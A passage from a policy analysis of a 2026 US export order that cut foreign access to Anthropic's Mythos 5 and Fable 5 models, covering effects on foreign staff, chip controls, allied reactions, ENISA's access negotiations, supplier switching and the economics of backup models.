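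That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. SEMI points out that American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the deemed-export rule, and many people who were born or trained abroad are citizens or permanent residents. If a laboratory had 1,000 technical staff, 700 of them foreign-born, and 400 of those 700 had citizenship or a green card, the rule would cover 300 people, or 30 per cent of the staff. Losing them would still do the laboratory serious damage.

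Ordinary deemed-export rules would also affect fewer people than the June order did. Those rules depend on the person's country, so a Canadian engineer needs no licence for technology that the company could send freely to Canada. The order did not distinguish between countries, so it shut out Canadians as well as Chinese.

There is also little evidence that staff or projects have moved abroad because of this. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no example of either. The order lasted 18 days, which is too short for most people to find a job in another country, and Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. Moving would not have restored their access anyway, because the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere. They would have had to join a developer outside American control.

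A lasting order might have a larger effect. The encryption controls had been in force for years before RSA had strong encryption written in Australia. An engineer who leaves an American laboratory for a foreign one takes knowledge of how to train a leading model, and no later order can recover it. A permanent ban on foreign staff could therefore speed up independent development abroad, one of the routes a cut-off is supposed to leave slow.

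### Computing controls and the next open-weight model

Cutting off access to hosted models cannot stop Alibaba from using chips in Johor to train its own models, which keep running after Anthropic closes Alibaba's accounts. A company like Manus is easier to cut off because it is a customer, but doing so would mean judging companies by where their founders come from. The foreign employees of American laboratories are the easiest to cut off, and their employers have already vetted them.

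Controls on computing can make a cut-off more effective by delaying the open-weight model that would replace the hosted one. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing.

Suppose each major Moonshot release matches the best closed model of two months earlier, roughly as K3.1 Pro did. A capability that arrives just in time for a release lags by two months, while one that just misses it lags by two months plus the wait for the next release. If releases are six months apart, the lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five. If they are twelve months apart, it ranges from two to fourteen and averages eight. The slower schedule would add an average of three months to the time a prompt and lasting cut-off could gain.

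The real gain would probably be smaller, because other developers would fill some of the gap. The new rule does not restrict Amazon, for example. Moonshot also publishes updates between major models, as it did with K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3. But a developer short of chips may produce weaker models as well as later ones, and the calculation leaves that out.

Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that chip controls work at all, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. That is a good reason to be cautious about confident forecasts. But Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop K3, so its progress partly reflects a gap in the controls that the US government had not yet closed. Washington is also only partly responsible for the chip shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy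 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of chips such as Nvidia's H200 for China, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged its laboratories from buying them, to help Chinese chipmakers.

The rule does not affect models that are already public. A hacking group can fit Kimi K3 on 18 H100s, about a fortieth of the number that requires a licence.

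## How allies reacted: approved access, backups and sovereign AI

Chinese developers had years to prepare for American restrictions, but allied governments had no warning of the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June, allied politicians mostly complained and promised independence. Over the following months, European officials put much of their effort into getting more access to American models.

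### Statements in June

G7 leaders met at Evian in France a few days after the order. WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a working lunch on 17 June with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He asked the United States to share its best models and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

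Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said he could not think of a more trusted partner than Europe (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the order showed that "tech sovereignty was never abstract". His Finnish colleague Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight, and his German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

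These statements are weak evidence of a change in policy, because many European politicians already wanted more independence before the 12 June order. The European Commission had published a large package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, so the order can't have caused it, though it may have helped it politically. Nolan reports that the package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and targets about €422 billion of investment, though the Commission had not confirmed who would pay. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

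Macron's most specific idea at Evian was trusted-partner access, the arrangement Anthropic already used for Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks on how this could work for the most advanced models. The difficult question is who approves the partners, because if Washington alone decides, an ally's access still depends on American consent. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Associated Press that people at the meeting had discussed several proposals and that the consensus was "we need something", which is far short of an agreed scheme. Nine days later Washington approved its own list of partners for Mythos 5, and the organisations on it were American.

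### Who got Mythos

Shortly before the order, foreign organisations were joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for approved defenders. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times report that access had gone to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. ENISA, however, had apparently only been offered access. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said Anthropic and the agency were still working out how to make the access secure.

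ENISA then learned in June that it could no longer have access, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Some American defenders, including Dragos and Cisco, could still use Mythos Preview, the version from April, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). So they lost only the improvements in Mythos 5, while ENISA had no version at all. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept access.

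When the US government lifted the controls on 30 June, Fable returned worldwide but Mythos 5 did not. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic’s Fable AI but not Mythos* reports that Australian security agencies had gained access to a preview only two weeks before the order, and that it was unclear when Australian partners would get Mythos back. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and warned that it undercut global AI safety.

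ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, when Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). That was 90 days after the order, but the controls were in force for only the first 18. Most of the remaining delay seems to have come from negotiation. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports months of argument over the scope of access, which is limited to defensive work. The order could still have slowed these talks after it ended, because Anthropic was coordinating with the US government over foreign partners.

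The EU could also apply some legal pressure. Regnier had said in the spring that once the Commission's powers under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, took effect in August, it would make sure it got Mythos if needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Commission has not said whether this pressure influenced Anthropic (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). Even if it did, a regulator's right to examine a model doesn't let a hospital or a bank use it. If the US forbade access while the EU demanded it, Anthropic would have to break one side's rules.

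OpenAI was quicker, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. ENISA had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). Using a second American company made the agency less dependent on Anthropic, which helps if one company refuses access but may not help if the US government does.

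Access to the newest model soon narrowed again. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, at first only to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. ENISA did not get access. Britain's AISI did not get it either, and for the first time could not test a new Anthropic model before release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Comparable American organisations got early access, and British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. The June controls were no longer in force, so the company may have chosen this itself or responded to informal pressure.

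Foreign companies may have gained more from a less noticed change, which Anthropic announced on 21 August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company let customers on its enterprise plans scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model their own instructions, so they can't ask it to write an exploit. The announcement sets no condition on nationality, so a manufacturer in Stuttgart could apparently have Mythos 5 check its software without being on any government's list.

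### Evidence of switching

Graylin and Rosenwasser make the strongest claims that customers turned elsewhere, citing three announcements which they consider responses to the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

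The order may have influenced the advertising and perhaps the release dates, but Z.ai would almost certainly have released GLM-5.2 anyway, because nobody trains and tests a model like that overnight. Sakana's slogan shows that the company thought customers were worried about export controls. Neither the release nor the slogan shows how many customers left an American supplier.

The OpenRouter figures at least measure use. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. The two figures may not be comparable, because the second covers only the most popular models. More importantly, the rise began about a year and a half before the order, so something else must have caused most of it.

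OpenRouter's users are also unusual. They have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, and the figures leave out large companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic. The share is measured in tokens, which exaggerates the importance of cheap models. If a developer spends half its budget on an American model and half on a Chinese one that costs a tenth as much per token, the Chinese model will account for 91 per cent of the developer's tokens.

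Price probably explains much of the rise. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of companies backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, in which nearly half of respondents ran most of their work on open-weight models. Many of these companies are American and have little reason to fear a cut-off based on nationality. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also attributes the appeal of open models in poorer countries to their low price and the ease of adapting them to local needs.

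A better test would compare American and foreign customers on the same platform before and after 12 June. If foreign customers moved to Chinese models faster than American ones only after that date, the order would be a likely cause. If use of Chinese models rose similarly in both groups, price or quality would be a more likely cause.

### How states use network hubs

Woodward and Rogoyski explain the allies' reaction with a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many international networks run through a few hubs. For example, most large banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging company in Belgium, because other banks use it. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. American officials searched SWIFT's records for terrorist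 payments after the attacks of September 2001. The state can also cut an opponent off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

A hosted model can be used both as a chokepoint, to cut off access, and as a panopticon, to monitor users. The June order used Anthropic as a chokepoint. Anthropic's detection of Chinese state-backed hackers in 2025 resembles the panopticon effect, although a company did the monitoring rather than a government. The two uses conflict, because when customers leave for fear of being cut off, the provider can no longer monitor their traffic.

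Repeated cut-offs drive customers away because each one makes the next seem more likely. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) lists earlier cut-offs that served as warnings. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Customers who leave also fund alternatives, which makes it easier for others to leave.

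AI models are in one way easier to leave than SWIFT, because a company can switch models on its own, while a bank needs a payment network that other banks also use. American leverage is therefore strong for a model like Mythos 5, which has few rivals, but weak for a model that summarises emails, which is easy to replace.

### When a backup is worth buying

A customer can also stay with its American supplier and keep a backup. Let p be the yearly probability of a cut-off, L the loss it would cause, and C the yearly cost of the backup. If the backup would prevent the whole loss, it is worth buying when

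p × L > C

Suppose a European company would lose €200 million in a cut-off, and a backup costs €8 million a year. The backup is worth buying if the company puts the probability of a cut-off above 4 per cent a year (8/200). A company that raised its estimate from 2 per cent before June to 5 per cent afterwards would now buy the backup, because its expected loss would have risen from €4 million to €10 million a year. A single order can therefore change many decisions even if a cut-off still looks unlikely.

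Most backups prevent only part of the loss. If L′ is the loss that remains even with the backup, the rule becomes

p × (L − L′) > C

An open-weight model that can prevent 70 per cent of the loss saves the company an expected €7 million a year, less than the €8 million it costs.

A standby contract with a second American supplier may be a better buy than an open-weight backup. Suppose the contract costs €1 million a year, the second model is just as good, and 40 per cent of cut-offs would affect both suppliers. The contract saves an expected €6 million (0.05 × 0.6 × €200 million). That leaves an expected loss of €4 million, so adding an €8 million open-weight backup would cost more than it saves, even if the backup were perfect. Such contracts would make many companies less dependent on Anthropic but no less dependent on the United States.

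A government may reach a different answer, because a hospital or electricity company that stops working harms more than its owners. If the loss to the whole country is €500 million instead of €200 million, the remaining expected loss is €10 million and the open-weight backup is worth its cost. This gives governments a reason to pay for backups or require them in essential services.

These probabilities are invented, and the real probability is hard to estimate from a single order that lasted 18 days. The loss also depends heavily on how long a cut-off lasts. A company that could wait three weeks may not need a backup.

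Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries that produce leading models, plus an open-weight model. They advise customers to store the weights themselves, because a government could close a foreign hosting service as easily as an API, and to practice switching to their backups regularly. Customers also need machines to run the weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, more than three times the number needed just to fit it in memory.

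The US government follows similar advice. In a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, a week before the order, it told its national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

### How far independence is possible

Many of the politicians who reacted in June wanted more than a backup to keep essential work going. They wanted sovereign AI, which a state can keep using without another state's consent. Almost every country could realistically run models this way, but not train the best ones.

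CNAS's Sovereign AI Index found that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, the large general models that developers build products on, come from the United States or China. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracks have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. The index concludes that a country that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly becomes dependent on another part of the American supply chain, such as the chips.

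The French AI and Digital Council argues that data centres in France might give the French government some bargaining power. But the US government could still order an American company to switch off a service running there, because the company would control the model wherever it ran.

The EU's plans are small beside those of the leading American AI companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the EU plans four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. Colossus 2, a single project run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, already has about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain's plans include more public computing, an open-weight national model and a £500 million fund for domestic companies, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government does not claim to be catching up with the leaders.

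Falling costs help countries that can accept an older model, because a determined state can build something like last year's best. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took $80 million of computing to train would take about $10 million two years later, even if chips did not improve.

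That would be enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, but it may not be enough against an attacker with a newer model. Woodward and Rogoyski think that secure national computing for running existing models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. They expect single training runs for the best models to exceed $1 billion by 2027. They argue that for a country with little money, spending on basic security, such as patching software, almost certainly gives more protection than training a model.

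Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models instead of joining the race. She questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost. Her argument is sensible for most office work, but models with similar average scores can differ widely in a particular skill, such as writing full exploits, which Kimi K3 did very badly.

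The French council disagrees with Wachter and wants Europe to build leading models of its own. It proposes favoring European suppliers in public purchasing and devoting a share of public computing power to building these models. It also sees a chance to recruit foreign engineers from American laboratories, but admits that France has few jobs at the leading edge of AI. Purchasing rules can give companies such as France's Mistral more customers, but public agencies would have to accept a weaker model when the best one is American.

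### Chinese models or American conditions

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that cut-offs push foreign governments and companies towards Chinese open-weight models, because these are the easiest alternatives to get. They point out that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen. The opposing view is that allies have no equal alternative to the best American models and will accept conditions to keep access to them.

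The United Arab Emirates' choices partly support both views. It uses Qwen, but it also accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a deal on a five-gigawatt AI campus. ENISA's behaviour supports the second view. After losing the offer of Mythos, it kept negotiating for three months and accepted restrictions on how it could use the model, even though it could not get the latest version. Macron also responded to the order by asking for American models. However, ENISA is a security agency, so it would be less willing than most companies to rely on a Chinese supplier.

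Each view is probably right about a different kind of work. A ministry can use Qwen to translate documents and still want Mythos to check its networks. Cheap open-weight models were already gaining customers for routine tasks before the order, and a cut-off gives people one more reason to choose them. To find serious software flaws, allies have so far waited for American access or gone to another American company.

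The Chinese government can't switch off a copy of Qwen running in Rome, but the US government could press allies not to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country's backup may be subject to the same American politics as the service it was meant to replace.

### Criteria, notice and guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski want the United States to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance and protect access for allied defenders. Anthropic also wants clear rules, though it benefits from any rule that lets it keep foreign customers.

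Published criteria would help customers estimate how likely they are to be cut off. If the criteria limited cut-offs to models that add substantially to what attackers can already do, a translation company could reasonably ignore the risk. But officials would still have to judge the evidence quickly, and the next administration could change the criteria. Criteria written into law, with a court able to review decisions, would be more convincing than an executive policy.

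Advance notice of a cut-off would reduce the loss. If 30 days' notice let the company in the earlier example halve its loss to €100 million, its expected loss would fall to €5 million a year, and the €8 million backup would no longer be worth buying. But attackers would also get 30 more days of access. A government could reserve immediate cut-offs for cases where it has evidence of serious danger, and make each one expire after a week or two unless the government publishes its reasons.

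Guaranteeing access for defenders would address the worst effect of the June order on allies. Governments could agree in advance on a list of security agencies, electricity companies and hospitals that keep access to a model when others lose it. The list would need to be fairly short, because an intruder could try to reach the model through any organisation on it. Anthropic's scanning service suggests a way to include more defenders, since a government could stop direct use of a model but let the scans continue. Even scans carry some risk, because a list of flaws in widely used software would also help an attacker who obtained it.

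None of these measures would remove the American government's power to cut off access, so some allies would keep looking for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski think such assurances are never fully credible, and cite Europe's decision to build Galileo despite its alliance with the United States. A promise is easier to believe when breaking it would harm whoever made it, and Europe has some leverage because ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe could threaten to restrict those machines, but that would be an extreme response to losing a model for 18 days, so the threat would be believable only against a much longer cut-off.
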